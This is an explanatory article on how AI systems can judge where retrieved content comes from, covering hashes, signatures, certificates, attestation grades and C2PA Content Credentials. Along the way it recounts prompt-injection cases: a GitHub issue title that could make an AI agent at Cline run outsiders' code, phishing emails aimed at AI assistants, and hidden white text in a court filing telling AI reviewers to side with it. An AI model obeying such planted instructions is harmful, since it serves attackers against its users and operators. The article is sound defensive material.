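# Attested, verified, unverified and unknown: establishing where an AI system's information comes from

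## What is provenance, and why does an AI system need it?

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what people or machines have done to it since. Art historians use the word for a painting's ownership history. For a web page or document, the record might include the publisher, the publication date and any later edits. The source is the person, organisation or system the content supposedly comes from.

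Provenance matters because AI systems now answer questions and take actions using material that nobody has vetted for them. A language model on its own produces text from patterns it learned from a large body of writing, and that learning stops at some date. For the model to give today's share price or summarise a company's contracts, the software around it has to fetch outside content and add it to the text the model reads before answering. Engineers call this retrieval.

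### How outside content reaches a model

Web search is the most familiar way for a model to get outside information. The model writes a query, a search service runs it, and the results are added to the text the model reads. The model may then search again. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, each result includes the page's address, title, content and date of last update. None of these fields shows whether anyone has checked who runs the site. Developers can choose sources by hand by limiting searches to a list of approved domains.

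Companies also let models draw on their own stores of documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. It begins with outside sources in raw form. Software cuts them into passages and indexes each one by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds and ranks the passages that seem relevant, then formats the best of them into the model's prompt. The model generates an answer, and the system delivers it, with any corrections. An attacker may be able to change that answer just by planting a passage among the sources, without touching the model or the user's question.

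The third route is the tool call, a request from an AI system to an outside program such as a database or a calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the output is added to the conversation. The model receives a description of the tool and the result, but never the code that produced the result. A common way to set up these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

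In all three routes, the application joins its developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched material into one run of text, which the model continues one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C contrasts this with SQL, the language of most databases. A programmer can mark an input to a SQL database as data, and the database engine will then never execute it as a command. A language model has no such division between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or wrap retrieved text in markers, and these measures lower the risk that the model will follow commands in the data. David C doubts that they will ever remove it, because the underlying technology does not distinguish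 between the two. The address and date attached to a search result are also part of the text the model receives, and the author of a page can write text that imitates them.

### Two harms

One risk is that the system accepts false information as fact. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a made-up article on his own website ranking himself as a champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. ChatGPT and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results then repeated the claim. Germain wanted to find out how easily a motivated person or business could get such tools to spread a lie, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

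The subject was trivial, but the same thing has happened with medicine. In April 2024, several chatbots described a made-up condition, "bixonimania", as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Some brought it up when people had asked only about discoloured eyelids.

Chatbots do not seem to accept everything they retrieve. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they did better than the testers had expected. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions around false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. One plausible reason the chatbots did better here than with Germain's hot-dog record is that state propaganda attracts fact-checks and rival reporting, which a search will also find, whereas nobody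 had written a rebuttal of the record. If that is right, chatbots are most easily misled on obscure topics where a single page is the only evidence, and that is where the identity of the page's author matters most.

The other harm is prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in content that a model will retrieve, so that the model follows them. An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, shows how far the effects can spread. In December 2025 the company set up an automated process in which Claude read every new issue (a bug report or request) that anyone filed on its public GitHub page. Claude could also run commands on the machine running the process. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that instructions in an issue title could therefore make Claude run an outsider's code, which could expose the company's publishing credentials. A security researcher, Adnan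 Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and, after hearing nothing, made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the process within half an hour, but when replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

The rogue version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the blog grith.ai, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that no malicious code reached anyone. The grith.ai account emphasizes that thousands of developers received, without consent, an agent with full access to their systems. Both descriptions fit the events, and the outcome was mild because the intruder chose to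 install OpenClaw rather than malicious code.

Attackers also send such text directly to ordinary users. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

Researchers have studied how to plant bad content far more than how to check content before a system retrieves it. Xu and colleagues collected 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which mainly concern material planted before retrieval. Of the 56 papers they collected on defences, only 4 mainly concern measures at that stage, such as provenance checks. These figures count papers, not real attacks, so they are little guide to how often such attacks are tried, but they do suggest that the stage before retrieval is the least defended.

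### Four questions about a piece of content

Checking the origin of the information would have helped in only some of these cases. To see which, we need to separate four questions that people often confuse: who published the information, has anyone altered it, is it true, and may its author give the system instructions?

Germain's article was false, even though it was clear who had published it. It was on his own website, and a flawless record of its origin would have identified him.

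A file can be unaltered and still come from an unauthorized source. When Cline's engineers compared the rogue release with the previous one, the main program matched byte for byte. The intruder had changed only a small settings file, adding a new version number and a command to install OpenClaw. A tampering check on the main program would have passed, even though Cline had not published the package.

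Provenance cannot establish whether information is true, although that is what people most often expect it to do. *Public content provenance for organizations*, guidance that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote jointly with the NCSC, describes provenance as factual information about the history of content "without making assertions about the value or truth" of it. The guidance also holds that provenance gives the public a means of assessing accuracy. The two statements are consistent if provenance is evidence that readers use to judge the content for themselves. For example, a reader who knows that a dosage table came from a national medicines regulator can consider that regulator's record. Knowing that information is true also does not reveal where it came from. A journalist's source in a dangerous place may give an entirely accurate account but remain anonymous for safety.

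The question of who may give instructions has no close counterpart for human readers, who do not usually obey a document just because it contains an order. On 24 July 2026 a litigant without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court that contained tiny white text, invisible on the page but readable by software. The text directed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it, according to the judge's order, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The court knew who had written the motion, and the document was unaltered since filing, but neither fact gave a party to the case any right to direct a tool that the court might use to assess it.

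The injection did no harm. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court uses no AI to process documents and that a person there noticed the odd white space. When 404 Media's reporters uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, ChatGPT rejected the motion. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, but the test shows that an injection can fail.

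Developers decide in advance whose instructions count. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic names three "principals": the company, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. The author of a retrieved web page is not a principal, even if that author's identity is well established. Users are entitled to give instructions, but they can still be wrong about the facts.

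Provenance concerns who published something and whether anyone has altered it. "Attested", "verified", "unverified" and "unknown" describe how much evidence supports a claim of origin. The strongest evidence usually involves cryptography.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short value computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. Cline's engineers used a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, to establish that the two copies of their program were identical. A reader can detect alteration with a hash alone only if they got the correct value from a safe place, because a forger who can replace a notice on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it.

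A digital signature removes that weakness. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out. The signer uses the private key to turn a document's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Suppose that a clinic posts the notice OPEN 9, meaning that it opens at nine. For a toy hash, number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, add them up together with the digit, and keep the remainder after division by 33. The letters of OPEN come to 15 + 16 + 5 + 14 = 50, the 9 brings the total to 59, and the remainder is 26. Let the clinic's private key be 7 and its public key be 3, both used with the number 33. To sign, the clinic raises the hash to the power of 7 and again keeps the remainder:

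26⁷ = 8,031,810,176, which leaves 5 after division by 33.

The clinic posts the signature, 5, next to the notice. A reader raises 5 to the power of 3, gets 125, and divides by 33. The remainder is 26, which matches the hash the reader computes from the notice, so the signature is valid.

Now somebody changes the 9 to an 8. The total falls to 58 and the hash to 25, but the posted signature still gives 26, so the check fails. To make it pass, the forger would need a new signature that gives 25, and signatures are made with the clinic's private key.

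This is the core of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, with very small numbers. A forger could try all 33 possible signatures here, but the numbers in real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. The toy hash is also flawed, because NOPE 9 contains the same letters as OPEN 9 and so has the same hash, which means the clinic's signature passes on both. Designers of real hash functions try to make such matches infeasible to find, and a signature is no more secure than the hash it uses. Even a perfect signature shows only that whoever holds the private key signed these exact characters. It would still pass if the clinic had got its own opening hours wrong.

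The reader also has to know that the public key belongs to the clinic, since anyone can create a pair of keys and post one under the clinic's name. The reader can check this with a certificate, a statement that a given key belongs to a named party or web domain. It is signed by a certification authority, an organisation whose business is to check such claims. The checker keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts and rejects certificates that do not lead back to one of them. The reader still has to trust the authorities on this list, but there are far fewer of them than the thousands of unknown publishers the reader would otherwise have to trust.

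The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security compares a service that vouches for content to a notary. The notary confirms a person's identity, witnesses the signature, stamps the document and keeps a register. A court that doubts the stamp can consult the notary and ask the profession's governing body whether the notary is licensed. The arrangement is valuable because the notary is independent, and the Centre warns that organisations that sign their own provenance records are unlikely to gain much trust by doing so. The Centre also notes that a cryptographic identity can belong to a person, an organisation or a device, or can be anonymous, so a valid signature does not always reveal the signer's name.

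Every such scheme depends on the holder keeping the secret. The intruder at Cline used a publishing token, which is a kind of password and not a signing key, but the weakness is the same. The package registry accepted the upload because the token was genuine. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens for that registry. Each release now carries a cryptographic attestation that ties it to a particular version of the source code and to the automated run that built it.

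## What separates attested, verified, unverified and unknown sources?

The attestation that Cline now attaches to each release is a publisher's statement about its own work. Somebody else still has to check the statement and find out who made it. People who build AI systems use "attested" for both the statement and a successful check of it, and they use "verified" almost as loosely. No published standard appears to define "attested", "verified", "unverified" and "unknown" together, so the definitions below are a working convention that separates what a source does from what a checker does.

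### Who attests and who verifies

Engineers have defined these jobs most carefully for a related problem, which is how one computer can tell whether another is running the software it should. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues divide the work among three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The attester produces evidence about itself, such as a signed list of the software it has loaded. The verifier compares that evidence with a policy and issues a result. The relying party applies its own policy to the result to decide what to do. For instance, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that has not passed.

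The same roles apply to documents. A medicines regulator that signs a dosage notice is the attester, and the signature is its evidence. Software that checks the signature and looks up who holds the key is the verifier. The AI system that draws on the notice, or the company operating it, is the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues allow one machine to be both verifier and relying party. A source cannot prove its identity just by stating it, because a forger can make the same claims as the real regulator.

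The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester obtains the result once and shows it to everyone. A certificate works much like this, because the regulator obtains it once and presents it to every reader. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier each time, as an employer contacts a candidate's former university. The passport model takes less effort, but the relying party may be using an old result.

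Neither model establishes that the content is true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), from the web standards consortium W3C, defines these credentials as signed sets of claims, such as a digital diploma, and states that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". This vocabulary is now settled. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), all but two documents in the Verifiable Credentials family had become full web standards by May 2025.

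### The four categories

A source is attested when a valid signature ties a statement of origin to this exact content, but the checker knows the key and not who holds it. A source is verified when somebody has confirmed its identity through a check that does not rely solely on the source's word, whether or not the content is signed. A source is unverified when the content has a claimed or apparent origin that no check has confirmed. An unchecked signature does not change this. A source is unknown when there is no usable claim of origin.

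The categories differ in whether content comes with a claim of origin, whether that claim is bound to the content, and whether a check has confirmed the source's identity. Binding, usually through a hash, makes changes to the content detectable.

Suppose a medicines regulator publishes a notice giving 40 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug, and an AI system finds the notice in five forms.

| Form of the notice | Claim of origin? | Bound to the content? | Identity confirmed? | Category |
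|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with a key certified as the regulator's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Verified |
| Signed with an unidentified key | Yes | Yes | No | Attested |
| Unsigned, on the regulator's own website | Yes | Only while the page is in transit | Yes | Verified |
| Copied to another website under the regulator's name | Yes | No | No | Unverified |
| Quoted in a tool result that names no source | No | No | No | Unknown |

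The notice with the certified signature is the easiest case because the signature covers the text itself. The system can run the same check even if it fetches the notice from a stranger's website or a forwarded email. But if the retrieval software ignores signatures, the source is unverified, even though the file contains the evidence. The category describes what the checker has established, so it can change even when the notice doesn't.

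The signature made with the unidentified key is valid, so the text is exactly what the signer signed. The key may be a new one that the regulator has not yet had certified, or somebody else may have created it and put the regulator's name on it. An attested source is still useful, because two notices signed with one key come from the same holder, unless someone has stolen the key. An anonymous author can build up a track record this way without giving a name.

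The system verifies the unsigned page on the regulator's own website through its connection to the site. When the system connects, the web server proves that it holds the private key for a certificate issued to that domain, and encryption protects the page in transit. The checker also has to know that the domain is the regulator's, since the owner of a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate too. Nothing in the saved text proves where it came from, so a colleague who receives it by email cannot repeat the check unless somebody recorded the connection in a form that others can examine.

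A category applies to a particular claim, not to a whole page. If a pharmacy's blog reproduces the regulator's notice, the connection confirms that the page came from the blog. The blog is therefore verified as the page's publisher, but the regulator is unverified as the notice's author. The system can check the authorship by fetching the regulator's own page and comparing the two texts. AIEP, a small specification for classing the sources that AI systems use, applies "verified" more loosely, to any open web page that arrives over a fully encrypted connection and raises no integrity warnings. This definition doesn't distinguish publisher from author, so it would count the blog's copy as verified, along with a forgery on a well-run site.

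In the last form, a tool returns "maximum daily dose 40 mg" and nothing else. The system may have excellent evidence of which tool it called, and the tool's operator may even sign the results, but neither shows where the operator got the dose. Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, uses the term "semantic laundering" for the resulting confusion, in which data that passes through a tool takes on the tool's apparent trustworthiness instead of the standing of its actual source. Bondar proposes certifying data sources but not the content of the data.

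The categories do not form a single ranking from unknown up to verified, because a claim of origin can be strong in two separate ways. It can be lastingly bound to the content, and the identity behind it can be confirmed. The notice with the certified signature has both properties and the copy on the blog has neither, so the notice is plainly better. The notice signed with an unidentified key has only the lasting binding, and the page on the regulator's website, once saved, has only the confirmed identity. Which of these two is better depends on the use. For a system that needs to establish today whether the regulator recommends 40 mg, the website is much better evidence. For an auditor who wants to know next year whether anyone has edited the saved text, the signature is better, even without a name attached to it. "Verified" covers both the notice with the certified signature and the saved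 web page, so a system that stores only that word loses the information about whether the claim is lastingly bound to the content.

### Where "attested" is the highest grade

Specialists in confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a running program from the rest of the machine, rank the words differently. A talk at *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) listed "attested agent identity", meaning hardware-backed proof of which code an AI agent is running, among four open gaps. The speaker added that nothing in MCP ties a tool call to such proof. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual proposal posted with the IETF, would have registrars check hardware attestation as part of giving agents an identity. In this usage, an attested agent ranks above one that only presents a name.

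Attestation ranks high because a program that somebody has tampered with cannot supply its own clean report; an earlier program has already measured it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that starts up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, before letting it run, and signs the measurement. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. A verifier compares these measurements with known good values, and the device's manufacturer vouches for the bottom layer. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, a working draft by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), traces every attester's identity back to hardware in this way.

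So the two usages disagree less than they seem to. Hardware specialists usually use "attested" to mean that a verifier has accepted the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues name both steps when they write of systems that "have been attested and verified". The shorthand is useful for agents because it directs attention to the code that is running, and a company with a valid certificate can still be running compromised code. It is less useful for documents. Hardware can show which program produced a file, but a regulator's notice is authoritative because of the office that approved it, and most web pages come with no hardware evidence.

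Under the convention here, by contrast, a reader who sees "attested" will not mistake a valid signature for a confirmed name. Several agent projects also rank "verified" above "attested". Aether Forge, a small framework for building agents, has three tiers: verified (signed by the project's own attestor), self-attested (signed only with the agent's own key) and unverified. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* recommends endorsements backed by a registry over self-attestation. Hardware evidence counts as verified under the convention if it comes from an identified manufacturer and a verifier has accepted it, but only for the claim about the device. Writers can avoid confusion by calling such evidence "hardware attestation".

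"Attestation" has another sense in *PAGR* (2026), a mathematical framework for retrieval, where a passage attests any fact it asserts. This differs from extraction, in which a model interprets the passage as asserting the fact. A model might read 40 mg in the regulator's table as 400 mg, or take the figure from another drug's row. The signature on the notice would still be valid, because it covers the regulator's text and not the model's reading of it. *PAGR* therefore treats each extraction as a hypothesis and requires an independent check against the passage before the fact enters the database.

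### What telephone caller ID shows about self-awarded grades

American telephone companies grade their own attestations under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that places a call on the network signs the caller's number and adds a level of attestation. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, sets out the criteria. Level A means the company originated the call, can identify its customer and has confirmed the customer's link to the number. Level B means it originated the call and can identify the customer but has not confirmed that link. Level C is for calls that meet neither standard, such as those arriving through an international gateway. The receiving company can check the signature but has to take the level on trust.

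Many companies award level A when they should not. The FCC quotes figures from the caller-identity company Numeracle showing that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A, as does 93.4 percent of the robocall traffic from the companies that sign the most robocalls. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 robocalls with false numbers and an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers, a check that the definition of "verified" rules out because it rests on the source's word alone.

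The levels still have some value. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of companies that use its products. Robocalls made up 1.6 percent of the calls with an A, 3.8 percent of those with a B and 7.8 percent of those with a C. A call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A.

Both sets of figures can be right, because A is by far the most common level. Out of every 1,000 calls in the TransNexus data, 338 had an A, 57 a B and 80 a C. Multiplying by each level's robocall rate gives about 5.4 robocalls with an A, 2.2 with a B and 6.2 with a C. Nearly two-fifths of these signed robocalls therefore had an A, even though calls with an A were the least likely to be robocalls. Not every robocall is illegal, so the comparison with Numeracle's 48 percent is rough. A level can be informative on average and still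 give little protection against the people with the most reason to cheat. Among the ten worst signers, for example, 71 percent of calls had an A.

The FCC blames both vague criteria and dishonest companies, but it has also identified a difficulty that honest companies face. A company often signs for a reseller whose customers it has never met, or for a customer who got the number from a different company. The signer then knows only its immediate customer. An AI system that calls a tool which calls another tool is in much the same position. In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the levels into its rules, along with the steps a company must take before awarding each one.

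### Absence, ignorance and failure

None of the four categories describes a source that failed a check of its claimed origin. Suppose the regulator's certified signature accompanies the notice, but the dose now reads 400 mg and the signature no longer matches. Calling the source "unverified" would be technically accurate, since no check has confirmed it, but it would group the notice with thousands of ordinary pages that nobody has tried to check.

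Designers of older systems met this problem and gave failure its own label. DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, 2005) lists four outcomes for the software that looks up a name, including secure, bogus and indeterminate. An answer is secure if its signatures check out along a chain leading back to a key the software already trusts. It is bogus if it should have valid signatures but fails the check, and indeterminate if the software has no trusted key to start from.

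The remaining outcome, insecure, means that the software holds signed proof, from higher up the directory, that this part of the directory does not use signatures. An attacker who strips the signatures from an answer therefore gains nothing, because the directory shows that the answer should have had them and the software treats it as bogus. Ordinary web content rarely has any such proof. When an unsigned copy of the dosage notice turns up, a system usually cannot determine whether the regulator never signed it or somebody removed the signature. If the regulator published a signed statement that all its notices carry signatures, a system could treat a missing signature as a failed check.

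Networks on the internet announce which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a network that announces someone else's block can divert that traffic. The holder of a block can publish a signed record naming the network allowed to announce it. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines three outcomes for checking an announcement against these records. The announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the block but none matches, and "not found" if no record covers the block. For example, if the only record for a block allows network 64500 to announce it, an announcement from 64500 is valid and the same announcement from 64501 is invalid.

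The scheme has a flaw that provenance labels should avoid, which is that "not found" covers two different cases. Routers use it when they check an announcement and find no record, but Mohapatra and colleagues also recommend it for announcements that a router does not check. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation State Extended Community* (Mohapatra) lets routers pass the result to neighbours in the same network as a code, with 0 for valid, 1 for not found and 2 for invalid. It has no code for unchecked, so the next router cannot tell the two cases apart. This matters in practice. Bush (2018), in *Origin Validation Clarification*, reports that real implementations had more trouble with which routes to check than with how to judge them. The convention separates these cases only in part. Content with no claim of origin is unknown, but "unverified" covers both content whose claim nobody has checked and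 content whose claim somebody checked without reaching a result. A provenance record, the stored evidence behind a category, should therefore include whether anyone ran a check.

Intelligence officers make a similar distinction when they grade human sources. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, transcribes a 2003 NATO standard that rates a source's reliability from A to F. E is for a source that has "proved unworthy of any confidence", and F is for one that nobody has used before. An officer has reason to distrust an E source but no reason to trust or distrust an F source, so F is not the worst grade even though it comes last. Unknown sources resemble F, and treating them all as E would mean discarding every new source.

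The NATO scheme rates the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6, separately from the reliability of its source. A report from a usually reliable source is graded B6 if nobody can judge its credibility. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF for grading AI agents, similarly separates identity from past behaviour, so an agent whose identity lacks cryptographic verification can still have a high behaviour score. For NATO's top credibility grade, "confirmed by other sources", the officer must be certain that the report comes from a different source than the existing information, so five websites that copied one dosage notice would not qualify.

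### Is a failed check worse than no check?

Huston and Michaelson (2012), in *Validation of Route Origination Using the Resource Certificate Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, rank valid internet routes first, unknown ones second and invalid ones last. They advise against rejecting a route merely because it is unknown, since many legitimate networks had published no records. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to web pages, few of which carry a signature on their text. The case for ranking a failed check below a missing signature is that a mismatch shows the content is not what the signer signed, whereas missing signatures are normal.

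But the mismatch may have a harmless cause. Converting the regulator's notice from a PDF to plain text, or replacing two spaces with one, breaks a signature over the original file just as changing 40 mg to 400 mg does. Arends lists expired signatures and unsupported algorithms among the reasons for a bogus DNSSEC result, and notes that the checking software's clock may be wrong. Huston and Michaelson warn that the holder of a large address block who publishes a record for it can accidentally invalidate legitimate route announcements for smaller blocks inside it.

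A failed signature check is stronger evidence of forgery when accidental damage is rarer. Suppose a system retrieves 1,010 signed notices, and somebody has changed the dose in 10 of them, so about 1 in 100 is a forgery. All 10 forgeries fail the check. If file conversion has also broken the signatures on 50 of the 1,000 genuine notices, 60 notices fail, and 1 in 6 of those is a forgery. If conversion has broken only one genuine signature, 11 notices fail, and 10 of those are forgeries. A failed check makes forgery more likely in both cases, but most of the failures in the first are false alarms.

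Forgers can also adapt to the ranking. Someone who has changed the dose can delete the broken signature, so that the notice counts only as unverified. If systems penalise failed signatures but not missing ones, competent forgers will remove signatures, and the remaining failures will come mostly from clumsy forgers and accidents. DNSSEC prevents this by providing signed proof of which answers should have signatures. Without such proof, a harsh penalty for failure falls partly on publishers whose signatures broke by accident.

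An attacker may want a check to fail. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that if routers block invalid routes, someone who can insert a false record into the database can knock a legitimate network offline. Similarly, a vandal could circulate copies of the regulator's genuine safety warning with one space added. The added space would make the check fail, and a system that rejected everything with a failed check would discard the warning.

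A signature that fails verification is arguably stronger evidence against a source's claimed origin than a missing signature, but it is not direct evidence against the content. A notice whose signature does not match should not be attributed to the regulator on the basis of that signature. The dose it gives may still be right, and a fresh copy from the regulator's website may settle both where the notice came from and whether the dose is correct. If the fresh copy passes verification and the two texts differ only in their line breaks, there is no longer reason to suspect the first copy.

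This works only if "failed" means that a check produced an answer. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways in which their passport process can break down: the evidence does not satisfy the verifier, the result does not satisfy the relying party, or the verifier is unavailable. Only the first is a finding by the verifier against the evidence. If the relying party rejects a good result because its own policy is stricter, the claim of origin has not failed. If the verifier was offline, the source stays unverified because nothing was learned about it. A source also stays unverified if its signature uses an algorithm that the checker does not support, although Arends counts that case as bogus.

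The draft by Voit and colleagues comes closest to what is needed. A verifier gives each aspect of a device's trustworthiness a number in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (explicitly untrustworthy) or none. The "none" tier has separate codes for insufficient evidence, evidence the verifier cannot interpret and a verifier malfunction. Relying parties should treat insufficient evidence exactly as if nobody had made a claim. Content Credentials, a standard for signing images and other media, has its own validation states.

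A label alone still does not let anyone review the judgement later. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a message format that carries the context of a check along with its result, so that an auditor can reconstruct how the verifier reached it. For the dosage notice, a comparable provenance record would name the regulator as the claimed source, the signature check as the method and the operator's retrieval software as the checker. It would also give the time and the result, "content does not match signature", which is more useful than "failed" to someone working out whether the notice was forged or altered by a file converter.

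## How can a publisher sign content so that others can check its origin?

A publisher can store much of a provenance record inside the file it describes, so every copy includes it. The most developed method is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. It covers photographs, video, audio, PDFs and office documents. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added plain text, the form in which language models receive most of what they retrieve.

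### How the record fits together

In version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026), each record, or manifest, has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which device made it, how it has been edited, and the hash of its contents. The claim lists these assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim.

Suppose the medicines regulator publishes its notice of a 40 mg maximum daily dose as a PDF. Its publishing software hashes the file and stores the hash as an assertion. The software then writes the claim, signs it and embeds the manifest in the PDF. Adding the manifest changes the file, so the hash has to leave out the manifest's bytes. In one of the C2PA's examples, the manifest starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so the hash covers everything before byte 9,960 and everything from byte 14,173 onwards. The signing software must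 make sure that nothing an attacker could put in the excluded bytes would change how a reader's software interprets the file.

Suppose a forger changes 40 mg to 400 mg. The file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger corrects the claim, the signature fails. To get a valid signature, the forger has to sign the new claim with a different key. The new signature will be valid, but its certificate will not be the regulator's.

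A signer does not necessarily vouch for every assertion in the claim it signs. The C2PA divides assertions into two lists. Created assertions, which must include the hash of the file, are the signer's own responsibility. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as a name that a person typed in, and the signer confirms only that they were part of the record at signing. If an employee enters "Issued by the medicines regulator" in a form and the software lists this as gathered, changing the words later would invalidate the signature, even though nobody has checked whether they are true.

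Location data has the same problem, because many photographs carry a GPS position in ordinary metadata outside the manifest. Even when the hash covers that metadata, the signer takes responsibility for the position's accuracy only by copying the position into a created assertion. An AI system that reported every field as confirmed because the signature was valid would overstate the evidence.

When somebody edits a signed file, their software adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old ones. If a charity translated the regulator's notice and added a signed photograph, its leaflet would have three manifests: the regulator's, the photographer's and its own. A reader could check all three signatures but could compare only the newest manifest with the leaflet, because the older hashes describe the original files. The regulator's signature could therefore be intact even if the translation gave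 the dose as 400 mg. The manifests would correctly show that the charity started from the regulator's notice, but only the charity's signature would cover the translated text.

Later signers can remove certain earlier assertions, such as one that gives a photographer's location, but they must declare the removal and cannot rewrite an assertion.

Manifests often get lost because many websites discard embedded data when they resize a picture. To recover them, the C2PA uses a "soft binding", which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from what the picture looks like. Software can use it to find a copy of the lost manifest in an online repository. But two pictures may share a fingerprint, and the hash in the recovered manifest will not match a resized copy. The C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash. A soft-binding match is a good lead to the original,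 which the system should fetch before it treats the source as verified.

### What the validation states establish

The C2PA defines three states for a manifest. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the format's rules. A well-formed manifest is valid if its signature passes verification, the signature falls within the certificate's validity period and the check finds no revocation. A valid manifest is trusted if the certificate leads back to an authority that the checker accepts.

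The file itself is judged separately, and is valid only if the parts covered by the hash are unchanged and the manifest is valid or trusted. The notice altered to 400 mg could still contain a trusted manifest, because the forger could have left the claim and signature unchanged. A system that checked only the manifest's state would miss the alteration.

These results correspond to the four categories as follows.

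| Result of the check | Category | What the checker knows |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest | Unknown, or unverified if the content names a source | Nothing beyond what the content claims |
| Well-formed manifest, signature unchecked | Unverified | The record follows the format |
| Valid manifest, file matches | Attested | The holder of this key signed this file |
| Trusted manifest, file matches | Verified, for the certificate's holder | An accepted authority has identified the key's holder |
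| Signature or file does not match | Failed check | The file or the record differs from what the signer signed |

The holder of a signing certificate is often a product, not a publisher, so a verified signature may not show who published the content. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the C2PA specification introduced a default trust list for certificates that authorities issue to hardware and software. If the regulator prepares its notice in a commercial PDF editor, a trusted result may confirm only which editor signed the file, leaving the regulator unverified as the author.

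Operators of AI systems can close this gap. The C2PA lets checkers accept additional certificate authorities and lets users keep an address book of certificates whose owners they have confirmed by other means. An AI company could ask the regulator for its certificate through a known contact and add it to the address book. The C2PA does not allow software makers to fill in the address book in advance, so someone has to decide to add each certificate. That is practical for a few dozen regulators, but covering thousands of publishers would require a registry.

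### Who gets onto the trust list

A careless company can still sign false statements in a common format. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that its specifications set requirements for files, signing tools and checking tools but do not define how companies implement them.

A conformance programme is meant to fill that gap. It covers products that sign content, products that check signed content, and certification authorities, according to *C2PA conformance program*, documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. Authorities that meet the C2PA's certificate policy can join the trust list and issue certificates to signing products in the programme. An operator can look up a signer in the C2PA's Conformance Explorer, which lists the current products and authorities.

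Each product's signing certificate also contains an assurance level, 1 or 2. Level 2 means greater confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. The C2PA sets each product's maximum level based on its security design, including how it generates and stores keys. A particular copy of the product may get a certificate with a lower level.

Critics objected that applicants at first certified themselves, a weakness similar to the one that let telephone companies give robocalls level A. Applicants now sign a legal agreement with the C2PA, submit diagrams and documentation of their security, and answer questions from the programme's staff. The C2PA, not the applicant, sets the maximum assurance level. This is an improvement on self-certification, but the applicant still supplies the evidence, so much depends on how closely the staff examine it.

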